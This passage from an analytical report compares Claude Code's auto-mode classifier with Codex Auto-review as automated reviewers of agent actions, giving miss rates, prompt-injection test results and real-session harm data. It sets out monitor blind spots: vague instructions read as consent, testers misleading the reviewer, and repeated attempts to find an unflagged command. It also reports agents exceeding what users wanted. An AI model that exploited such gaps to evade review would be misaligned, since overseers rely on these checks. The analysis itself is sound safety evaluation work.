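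The classifier first answers only yes or no, and leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, it examines the same material again, reasoning step by step. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the first check alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the two checks together blocked 0.4%. But the second check also clears some harmful actions. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, adding the second check raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

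The classifier gets the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. The agent therefore can't argue for its own action, and hostile text on a web page doesn't reach the classifier directly. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated a vague instruction as consent. For example, one user had said "Clean up the PR", which doesn't clearly cover overwriting the project's shared history.

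Users can clear many blocks by telling Claude that the action is allowed, but they have to be specific. According to Anthropic's documentation, "you can force-push" doesn't clear the block unless the user also names the branch to be overwritten. Such an approval normally covers one action. Writing it takes more effort than clicking "approve", and users may give it more thought.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person, and auto mode resumes once the person approves an action. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent doing only harmless work would be blocked 20 times in about 5,000 actions, so false alarms alone rarely make Claude Code go back to asking.

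In some runs, the agent has nobody to ask. Anthropic originally ended these runs when they reached the limit, but by November 2026 it instead left the action undone and let the agent continue. That saves work after a false alarm, but it also gives a misbehaving agent more chances to find a command that the classifier misses.

These limits resemble a request budget in which only refusals count. As with a refund on approval, the agent has no reason to avoid needless requests. That would be a serious flaw if a person reviewed them, but with a classifier, a needless request takes only some computing and a short wait.

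### How Codex Auto-review differs

In Codex, the agent must request permission to leave its sandbox. With Auto-review switched on, the request goes to a second agent. In the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, 720 of the 10,000 actions needed review. Auto-review approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user, who therefore got three requests instead of 720.

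The reviewing agent has access to more information than Anthropic's classifier. It reads the main agent's visible messages and the results of its commands, and can look up missing context, but it doesn't see the main agent's private reasoning. The extra information helps it judge where a piece of data came from, but also exposes it to hostile text.

After a refusal, Codex instructs the main agent not to try to get the same result another way. It stops the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can overrule a refusal for one exact action, but the retry still goes through Auto-review, which may refuse it again.

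In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far. It also refused 99.3% of attempts to use planted instructions to run code, steal secrets or upload data. The second figure fell to 90.2% when the test also included deleting and tampering with data, though the researchers considered many of the additional misses too minor to block.

These results aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17% miss rate because the cases were different. Anthropic's classifier missed only 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, a much lower rate than on real cases, so artificial tests may also overstate how well OpenAI's reviewer works.

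Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands. It also can't catch harm done inside the sandbox, because it reviews only actions that would reach outside.

A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs offers a rough comparison of agents with and without these protections. The testers tried 72 prompt-injection attacks ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but on average only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. The sandbox may account for part of this reduction of about two thirds. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review.

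### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was, and separately on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live company database.

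Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. There was a gap at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This is the most relevant evidence available, because the work and the harm were real. But users chose their own mode, and they may have kept manual approval for their most dangerous work. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at companies that use auto mode, and one engineer switches out of it when working on live infrastructure. If many people do the same, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if both kinds of review were equally good.

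The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then appear in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, which would reverse the result. Anthropic did not publish the share of sessions flagged in each mode or the number of sessions behind the percentages. The safety systems may also have missed some harm.

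Other differences could have the opposite effect. Auto mode sessions may run longer and contain more actions, which gives each session more chances to cause harm. To settle this, Anthropic would have to assign users to a mode at random and count the harm per action across all their sessions. Until then, the controlled study with paid testers is better evidence that auto mode catches more, and the flagged sessions give no clear sign that this advantage disappears in practice.

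The savings in attention are easier to establish. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block. Anthropic picked these customers for a promotional article, but even they keep some decisions for people. An engineer at Nuro, which makes self-driving technology, checks every comment Claude writes on a colleague's code. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

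### Who reviews by default

Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers from August 14, 2026. It has since extended this default to every plan, for interactive sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code. Organizations with Anthropic's settings for protected health data still start with manual approval. So do automated runs, where the software blocks any action that needs approval unless the developer has set up a way to approve it.

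According to OpenAI, the user is still the default reviewer in Codex and has to choose Auto-review. The two companies' defaults are therefore quite different, although Codex's sandbox already prevents most requests.

### What is left for a price to do

An automatic reviewer removes most of the need for a price. If only three requests reach the user for every 10,000 actions, charging for them would save the user a few minutes at most and might deter the agent from making one of the three. The charge for asking the automatic reviewer should be close to zero because each check uses so few resources. A higher charge would only give the agent a reason to avoid being checked.

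Automatic review may also get users to read requests carefully, which a price alone would probably not do. If a price removed nine tenths of the harmless requests, most of those left would still be harmless. Auto-review kept more than 99% of requests away from the user, and the user has good reason to read the rest because the automatic reviewer has already refused them. But the user never sees the harmful actions that the automatic reviewer approves.

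Large companies could still need a limit. At the same rate, agents that take a million actions a day would send people 300 requests. A cap per reviewer would protect against overload, and a price that rises with the queue would help decide which requests go first.

Sandboxes, narrow standing permissions and risk tiers are easy to combine with a price. They remove requests that nobody needs to see, and a charge on the rest gives the agent a reason to choose a method that stays within its limits. With tiers, the designer can also charge for optional confirmations while keeping requests about irreversible actions free. That would avoid the main danger of a uniform price, provided the rules correctly classify irreversible actions and the agent can't choose the tier.
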